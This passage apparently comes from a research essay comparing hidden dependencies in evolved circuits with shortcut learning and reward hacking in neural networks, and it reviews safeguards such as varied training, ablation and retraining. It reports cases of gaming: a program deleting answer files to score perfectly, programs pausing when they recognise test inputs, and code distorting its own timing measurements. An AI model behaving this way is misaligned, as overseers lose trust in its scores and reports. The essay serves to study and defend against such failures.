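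The search methods differ as well. In the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant argues that the resemblance between deep learning and natural evolution is shallow, because current networks favour solutions with relatively few sequential steps, while evolution can accept a mutation that leads to ten million steps if they use little energy. The objection partly applies to the circuits, since a signal can travel round a feedback loop any number of times. It applies less to language models that write out their reasoning, because each new token adds more steps.

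*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares evolved networks with networks trained by gradient descent on the task of producing a single image. It challenges the assumption that a network which performs better must also have better internal representations. We may therefore learn little about how a design works from its score alone. But the evolved networks in the paper came from an open-ended search, whereas Thompson's search had a fixed goal, so the comparison does not carry over directly to his circuits.

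### Four conditions that make a hidden dependency likely

Instead of asking whether networks are like circuits in general, it is more useful to ask whether a particular kind of training meets the conditions that led to dependencies in the circuits. There are four:

1. The property affects the score.
2. The search can reach designs that use the property.
3. The property stays the same during the search.
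4. Using the property costs little.

A simple formula combines the first, third and fourth conditions. Suppose the property is present in a share q of the tests. Compared with a rival that ignores the property, a design that uses it has an average advantage of

q × gain − (1 − q) × loss − cost

Suppose a design that relies on a property scores 0.2 higher than one that doesn't when the property is present and 0.1 lower when it is absent, and loses a further 0.02 in every test. Its average advantage is 0.18 if the property is always present, and falls to zero if the property is present in 40% of the tests. A property therefore does not have to be constant for a search to favour designs that rely on it.

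The second condition is separate because a search cannot select a design it never tries. In Watson and Ficici's experiment, a large share of the possible controllers made the robot spin, while only a tiny share produced the textbook solution, which needed a delicate balance. Thompson's early runs with a yes-or-no score failed for a related reason.

Another anecdote from Lehman and colleagues illustrates the remaining conditions. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a ship. Solutions scored higher when they put less stress on the aircraft. Some applied so much force that the number representing it became too large to store and rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score. This was a scoring fault rather than a hidden dependency, but the same conditions apply to both.

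In another experiment, simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The objects always alternated, so networks evolved that reversed their last choice and ignored the objects. These networks had almost no connections, which suggests that a shortcut can be simpler than the intended solution. The researchers solved the problem by putting the objects in random order.

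However, removing one constant property may leave another. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The test inputs were always the same, and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received them. When Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster outside the test.

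### Supervised training

In supervised training, where a network learns from examples with known answers, features of the data can easily meet all four conditions. Colour fringes and hospital marks affect the loss, and the gradient can reach them because they are part of the input. They can stay the same throughout a collection of images, and learning a simple pattern takes up very little of a large network's capacity. More varied data makes the third condition less likely to hold, but the pathology models show that hospital marks can remain even in large collections.

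The circuits add little evidence that trained networks will learn such shortcuts. Zech and colleagues' experiments on the pneumonia classifier are better evidence because they used trained networks and varied the property directly.

The physics of a digital chip normally fails the first condition. Rounding errors can affect the score, but under ordinary backpropagation they mostly fail the second condition. Rounding errors that depend on the batch size often fail the third as well.

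An evolutionary search can exploit rounding errors without anyone planning it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* repeats a report from the computer designer Danny Hillis that simulated walking machines evolved to use a rounding error unknown to the programmers. It also mentions a genetic algorithm that was supposed to classify images but instead used timing to infer where each image was stored on a hard drive, and from that its label. The story about the classifier comes from an online comment, so it is weak evidence, but it shows why the second condition matters. A program might use such a cue if it can measure time, but a network that receives only the pixels cannot.

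### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning meets the conditions more easily, because the reward comes from measured behaviour. Any fault in the environment, the test harness or the grader can affect the reward. Software faults also tend to stay the same until somebody fixes them, and exploiting one may be much easier than doing the task.

The main limit is usually what the model tries, since training can't reinforce anything else. What it tries depends partly on what the environment allows. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary system for repairing computer programs, which scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and to the others in its population. The search could not have found this trick if the programs had been unable to delete files.

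A search can also find faults that people have missed for years. A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The network found a sequence of moves after which the game kept awarding points without advancing to the next level. This raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. Evolution strategies are not the usual form of reinforcement learning, but they too rely on the measured score.

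Language models may find more of these faults than the Q\*bert network could, because they start with some knowledge of how software and tests work. The GPU code that distorted its own timing shows that they can exploit such faults during training. The effect seen in o3 did not appear in Olmo 3, so models do not always learn to think about their graders.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that wrong rewards are a greater concern than biased data. Mistakes caused by biased data can become new examples that help correct the system, but when the reward itself is wrong, a better search will usually find better ways to exploit it.

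### Analog hardware

Networks on analog hardware are physically most similar to the evolved circuits. A device's stray effects change its output, so they can affect the score, and training on the real device can use at least some of them. Unlike evolution, physics-aware training is limited by the quality of its digital model.

Whether the third condition is met depends on the training method. Training on one device meets it, because the device's quirks stay constant and tuning to them does not hurt performance while the device stays the same. Training with new random noise at every step does not meet it. A model trained entirely on digital hardware cannot have exploited the quirks of an analog chip it never ran on, but it can still be sensitive to them, as Phi-4 was.

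The circuits are therefore good evidence about analog networks trained on a single device, and useful evidence about reinforcement learning with a fixed harness. They give little reason to expect a network trained by backpropagation on a digital chip to exploit that chip's physics.

### What would show how common hidden dependencies are

The circuits prove that a search can produce a design that works and scores well but relies on something nobody intended it to use. They also suggest looking for such dependencies among the things that affected the score but stayed constant during the search. They can't be used to estimate how often trained networks have such dependencies.

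The circuits come closest to supporting expectations about trained networks in Garvie and colleagues' experiment, where all ten robot controllers evolved in the top half of a chip failed in the bottom half. If the true failure rate were below 74%, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The failure rate was therefore probably high, but this result applies only to that chip, task and search method.

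Some studies of networks also provide rates, but these are narrow. The 14.5% rate of flagged submissions in SOL-ExecBench applies to only one kind of task, and the camera results for 47 image encoders measure sensitivity rather than exploitation.

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their searches surprise them. A survey would take fewer resources than new experiments, but it would miss dependencies that nobody had noticed. Testing a random sample of trained models, chosen before anyone knows whether they have a problem, would give a better estimate of how common dependencies are. Researchers would decide in advance which conditions to change and how large a drop in performance counts as a dependency, then publish the results for every model.

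The sample would have to be fairly large. If 5% of models had a dependency that the tests could detect, researchers would need to test 59 models to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they tested 100 and found none, the true rate would probably be below 3%.

To measure exploitation, researchers would also have to retrain some of the models with the suspected property varied or removed, as Zech and colleagues did when they changed the pneumonia rates. This would be expensive for large language models, so they might have to start with smaller ones. The estimate would still cover only the conditions they thought to change.

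## Which safeguards carry over from circuits to networks

People who train neural networks already use some version of every method that made evolved circuits portable. They vary the training conditions, exclude some designs in advance, retrain on the target and test the finished network. They also switch parts off to see what a network relies on, as Thompson did with his cells. But a method that works on a circuit of 32 cells may fail on a network with a billion weights, so the results with networks matter most.

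### What varied tests can select for

Suppose a search has to choose between three circuits, and five chips are available for testing.

| Circuit | Score on chip 1 | Score on each of the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If A and B are the only candidates, a search on chip 1 alone picks A, while a search that averages over all five chips picks B, so averaging removes the dependency on chip 1.

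Circuit C outscores both, but it works only because the same meter is attached to all five chips, much as Layzell's NOT gate worked only with the oscilloscope attached. Adding more chips would not lower C's score. The researcher would have to vary the meter too, because selection can act against dependence on a condition only if that condition varies.

A few successful tests also provide only weak evidence that a circuit will work on other chips. Suppose an engineer randomly picks five new chips that were not used in the search, and the circuit works on all five. If the circuit fails on a share p of all chips, the chance of five passes is (1 − p)⁵. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 45%, so five passes rule out only failure rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 10% would take 29 passes in a row. Chips from a single batch may share a quirk, which would make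 their passes even weaker evidence.

### Robots trained in varied simulations

Domain randomisation is the closest relative in machine learning of Thompson's Evolvatron, which kept chips at different extremes. A program changes the settings of a simulator, such as friction or lighting, while a network trains in it. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to maximise the average of J(θ, ξ), the network's score in a simulated world with settings ξ, over the whole range of settings.

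Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train two networks entirely in simulation (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). One estimated the cube's position from camera images, and the other moved the fingers. The table gives the first network's average error in estimating the cube's orientation.

| Simulated training images | Error in simulation | Error with the real cube |
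|---|---|---|
| Not varied | 3.95° | 128.83° |
| Varied | 6.52° | 7.81° |

The network trained without variation did better in simulation but was useless on the robot. Random guesses are off by about 126° on average if all orientations are equally likely.

For the network that moved the fingers, the choice of range mattered too. The researchers tested it on an easier task, turning a block to a series of required positions, up to 50 in a row without dropping it. With ranges set by hand, the network averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. They then trained a new network, using a program that widened each range whenever the network did well enough within the current one. After the same training time, it averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand, and a much longer run reached 32.0 on the real hand. Each real average comes from only ten trials, but the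 first two networks performed very differently on the real hand despite their similar simulation scores.

An older network from the same group had averaged 18.8 on the real hand. When the researchers reran it after modifying their equipment, it scored only 4.0, presumably because of the changes.

The best network for the Rubik's cube completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials. It needed a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned, and it completed no full scrambles with cameras alone.

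This network had a memory that it updated while handling the cube. A second network used the memory to predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of a trial, but within ten seconds more than 80% were right. The hand also took about 1.6 seconds less for later flips of the cube than for the first. When the researchers erased the memory partway through a simulated trial, the hand slowed down again.

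This network learned to identify the simulated world it was in and adapt to it, so varied training does not always produce a network that ignores the conditions. Adapting could fail in a world unlike any in training, but the real hand still completed several moves with a rubber glove on or some of its fingers tied together. The researchers did not measure how much worse it performed. Van der Weij and colleagues predict a similar outcome for reward-seeking, in which a language model learns to work out what each environment rewards.

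### Choosing what to vary

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots whose networks had trained only in simulation. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying background textures or lighting, so an engineer who varied only the scene's appearance would have missed much of the benefit.

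The robots also did better when the simulator changed its settings at every step instead of once per attempt. Jin and colleagues suggest that the constant changes led the network to attend to the relevant objects rather than the background. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) instead recommends changing each setting only as often as it changes in reality, which would keep a table's height fixed during a task.

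*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) describes experiments in which varying the camera's position helped a robot, but too much variation could make its move to the real world less successful.

Variation can also lower the score during training. *GzDRL* (2026) trained networks to balance a pole on a simulated drone, either with fixed physics or with the drone's mass and other properties varying by up to 10%. The network trained with varied physics scored 398 during training, and the one trained with fixed physics scored 428. But over 1,000 test flights with varied physics, the first averaged 643 and the second 440. The experiment was entirely in simulation, so it does not show that 10% variation is enough for a real drone.

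Language models that use software tools give the clearest test of whether varied training helps with faults absent from that training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the right tool and then introduced faults, such as a misleading description or a rival tool whose name suggested it was faster. A model with 3 billion weights, trained on tasks without faults, was right in 18.8% of these cases. Training on other kinds of fault, such as typing errors and duplicate tools, raised this to 23.0%. Including misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%.

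Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the condition that mattered, but more than a third came without that variation. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with tools that returned an error when first used. These errors lowered the original model's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points, but by only 23.1 points after the model was trained on the other faults and not on this one. The model had become more likely to try again. Trying again can help with several different faults, so variation sometimes also protects against conditions that were not varied.

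### Training data from several sources

Developers of image classifiers can vary the conditions by collecting pictures from several cameras or hospitals. They can also alter copies of the pictures, a method called data augmentation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as "feature removal", because it teaches a network to give the same answer whatever the alteration. Augmentation helps with pictures from new sources if the developer happens to alter the misleading feature.

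Researchers have also designed training methods that look for features that work equally well in every source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of these special methods with plain training, which pools all the pictures and minimises the average error. They used seven collections of pictures, each divided into sources such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and withheld one source at a time for testing. Across the 45,900 networks they trained, no special method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. With the settings chosen in the usual way, plain training scored 67.0% and the best special method 67.2%.

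The special methods added very little to plain training, which also used several sources and, for most of the collections, augmentation. This result is therefore not evidence against varied data.

The way researchers choose a method's settings can bring a dependency back. One of the collections consists of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each source. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on the familiar sources, a method called invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. When they used pictures from the withheld source to choose the settings, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Choosing settings is also a search, and selecting by accuracy on the familiar sources favoured networks that relied on colour. In practice, a developer who had labelled pictures from the new source could train on them instead.

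Later studies mostly agree. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites another 2025 study in which better-tuned plain training beat all the recent special methods on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks that combine several signals, such as video and sound, and found that special methods were only marginally better overall.

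The main exception was a task in which networks diagnosed faults in motors from vibration and sound. Under new operating conditions, the best special method scored 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for plain training and 99.9% for networks trained on data from those conditions. A method that had been among the best at recognising actions in kitchens came last on the motor task, so success on one task does not reliably predict success on another.

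### Rules that exclude a dependency

Some rules, like the ban on feedback at Tsukuba, make a dependency impossible, so no one has to test for it. One such rule for networks is to fix the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

Thinking Machines Lab's experiments showed that fixed arithmetic makes a language model's answers repeatable. In those experiments and with VeXact, exact agreement between the programs that generate answers and update weights also made training more stable. These results don't show that fixed arithmetic removes a hidden dependency from a finished language model, and nobody has yet found a dependency of this kind in one.

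Fixed arithmetic might even make exploitation easier. The underflow that Foerster's linear network exploited, for example, was perfectly repeatable.

The choice therefore depends on where the network will run. If it will always use the arithmetic it was trained with, fixing that arithmetic removes a source of error. If it will run on hardware that rounds differently or adds noise, its training should include some of that variation, as Büchel and colleagues' training did. Low-precision integers, which Sarkar and colleagues used in their language model, are a useful compromise because integer arithmetic is simple enough to reproduce on many chips.

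Another safeguard is to withhold misleading information from the network. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares this with other methods on coloured digits. The table gives the percent accuracy on digits whose colours no longer predict the label as they did in training.

| Training method | 500 training pictures | 2,000 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 69.0 | 90.0 |
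| Best special method | 74.5 | 91.5 |
| Plain training on grey pictures | 82.0 | 93.0 |

Removing the colour worked best, especially when there were few pictures. But the researchers knew that colour was the problem and could remove it without losing the shape of the digit. The hospital marks in Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays would be much harder to remove, because they were spread over most of the image.

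The equivalent rule for a program that acts is to limit its permissions, for example by making the files of correct answers read-only. The harness might still have other faults.

### Switching parts off

Ablation, the network version of Thompson's clamping, means removing part of a network or holding it at a fixed value to see what changes. It can show a developer what to fix, but it does not make the network more robust.

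Erasing a network's memory provides different evidence from reading information out of it. In the Rubik's cube experiment, the second network showed that the hand's memory contained the size of the cube. Only erasing the memory showed that the hand used something stored there, though not necessarily the size.

Researchers can remove an input in the same way. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models, which are networks that score another model's answers, in this case to questions about pictures. Testing them without the pictures revealed text-only shortcuts that were accurate on data like the training data but did poorly on other data. A training method the researchers developed to counter these shortcuts raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% in six tests on unfamiliar data. The test without pictures shows that the text alone can produce the right score, but a model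 may still use the picture when it has one.

Højmark and colleagues describe a more recent example, in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader and the model's behaviour changed. This change is stronger evidence than finding the representation, because it shows that the representation affected the model's actions.

But ablating part of a network may put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, so a drop in performance might come from that unusual state rather than the lost information. Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing the part's value with one it had on a different input. They can also suppress unrelated representations of similar strength to check that the effect is specific.

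Backup parts cause the opposite problem. Suppose two parts of a pneumonia classifier each output 1 when an X-ray has a certain hospital mark, and the classifier predicts pneumonia if their sum is at least 1. Removing either part doesn't change the prediction, because the other still outputs 1. Only removing both reveals the dependency. Thompson found such a group of cells in the corner of his circuit. A circuit with 100 cells has 4,950 pairs to test, but a network with a million parts has about 500 billion, and there are far more groups of three or more.

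Even a perfect ablation shows only what a network uses under the test conditions. It cannot show whether those conditions will change, because that depends on the world outside the network.

### Retraining on the target

When circuits failed at a new temperature, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran the search again at that temperature. Developers do something similar when they fine-tune a network, continuing its training on data from the place where they will use it. The motor experiment shows how useful such data can be, and a few slides from other laboratories restored much of the accuracy tumour classifiers had lost.

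A cheaper version retrains only the last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers have calculated. Suppose a pneumonia classifier's last layer computes

score = 2 × (shadow on the lung) + 3 × (hospital mark)

The developer collects a small set of X-rays with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each hospital. The mark no longer predicts pneumonia in this set, so retraining pushes its weight of 3 towards zero, while the model continues to rely on the shadow. The method works only if the earlier layers have already learned the right features and the developer knows about the misleading feature, because otherwise the developer cannot balance the set.

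The title of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes a strong claim for this method. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). Retraining could improve accuracy for the patient groups on which a classifier did worst, but the classifier remained susceptible to misleading features. This may be because an earlier layer can mix the shadow and the mark into a single feature, which the last layer cannot separate.

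Sometimes a developer has only a few unlabelled pictures from the new setting. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods for this case on three collections with misleading features. Most of the established methods did poorly, and some did worse than plain training. These methods try to make the network represent familiar and new pictures similarly, which can lead to matching backgrounds instead of objects. The paper's own method improved accuracy over plain training by 38.9% on pictures of birds and 49.5% on faces, but by only 6.6% on coloured digits.

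The timing of the new data also matters. *Physical AI* describes a study of robots pushing objects, in which training on a mix of simulated and real data from the start worked better than training in simulation and then fine-tuning on real data. Fine-tuning a robot that had already trained on the mix did not consistently help. Mixtrinsic evolution similarly mixed simulators and chips.

Retraining can also replace one dependency with another. Bashir and colleagues found that tuning a network to one optical chip made it worse on the others. Similarly, a classifier that a hospital fine-tunes on its own X-rays may learn to rely on that hospital's marks. Developers who want to use a retrained network elsewhere have to test it again.

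### Testing after the search

Stoica and colleagues found several faulty gates by testing them on longer sequences of inputs than the search had used. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, test language models in a similar way, by changing simple questions slightly and asking them repeatedly. Their 544 questions come in families of four, such as four questions about the colours of letters in a sign. A model passes a family only if it gets every question right on every try.

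The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the question families on average. To pass a family, a model had to answer each of four questions correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in certain families. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

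A model could fail a family because it depends on a particular wording or picture, or because its answers vary even when the question is repeated exactly. Telling these causes apart requires comparing repeated answers to one question with answers to its variants. The failure rates do not apply to simple questions in general, because each family started from a question that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong.

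Other stress tests target particular weaknesses. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of 21 models, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while misleading information about the tools lowered it by roughly 40. Larger models were not reliably better. In one model family, the loss from misleading information rose from 42.9 points with 8 billion weights to 50.9 with 32 billion. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) built a test around misleading features in pictures, and the best model of the time scored only 37.9%.

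Such tests are most informative when the conditions are new to the network, which is hard to ensure for a model trained on much of the internet. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the standard image datasets are no longer hard enough for large models, possibly because their training data already included similar images.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, checked this for CLIP, an image-text model whose strong results on drawings and paintings had seemed to show that it could handle unfamiliar styles. They found at least 16 million drawings, paintings or similar images among the about 200 million pictures in a common training collection. When they trained new copies of CLIP on 57 million ordinary photographs, the copies did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings. Testing the original CLIP on drawings was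 therefore no more independent than testing an evolved circuit on a chip used in the search that produced it. A developer can still use CLIP on drawings, but its success there is weak evidence that it will handle a style missing from its training data.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it removes or reveals | What it misses | Strength of evidence in networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying simulations, data or faults | Mainly dependencies on the conditions that vary | Anything that every training condition shares | Strong for robots; good for tool-using language models, from one small model |
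| Special training methods for several sources | Some features that work in only one source | Features that mislead in every source | Weak; little average gain over plain training |
| Fixing the arithmetic | Effects of batch size and of differences between programs | Reliance on the fixed arithmetic itself | Strong for repeatable answers and stable training; untested against exploitation |
| Withholding information or permissions | Reliance on a known cue or fault | Unknown cues, and other routes to the same information | Good where the cue is easy to separate |
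| Ablation | Reveals parts or inputs that affect the result | Backup parts, and conditions outside the test | Good for single parts or inputs; weaker for large groups |
| Fine-tuning on the target | Many mismatches with the new setting | Later changes, and new dependencies on the target | Good with enough labelled data; mixed otherwise |
| Retraining the last layer | Some reliance on a known misleading feature | Unknown features, and features that earlier layers have mixed | Mixed |
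| Stress tests and close variants | Reveal failures under the tested changes | Untested conditions, and the cause of a failure | Strong for finding failures; weak for estimating how common they are |
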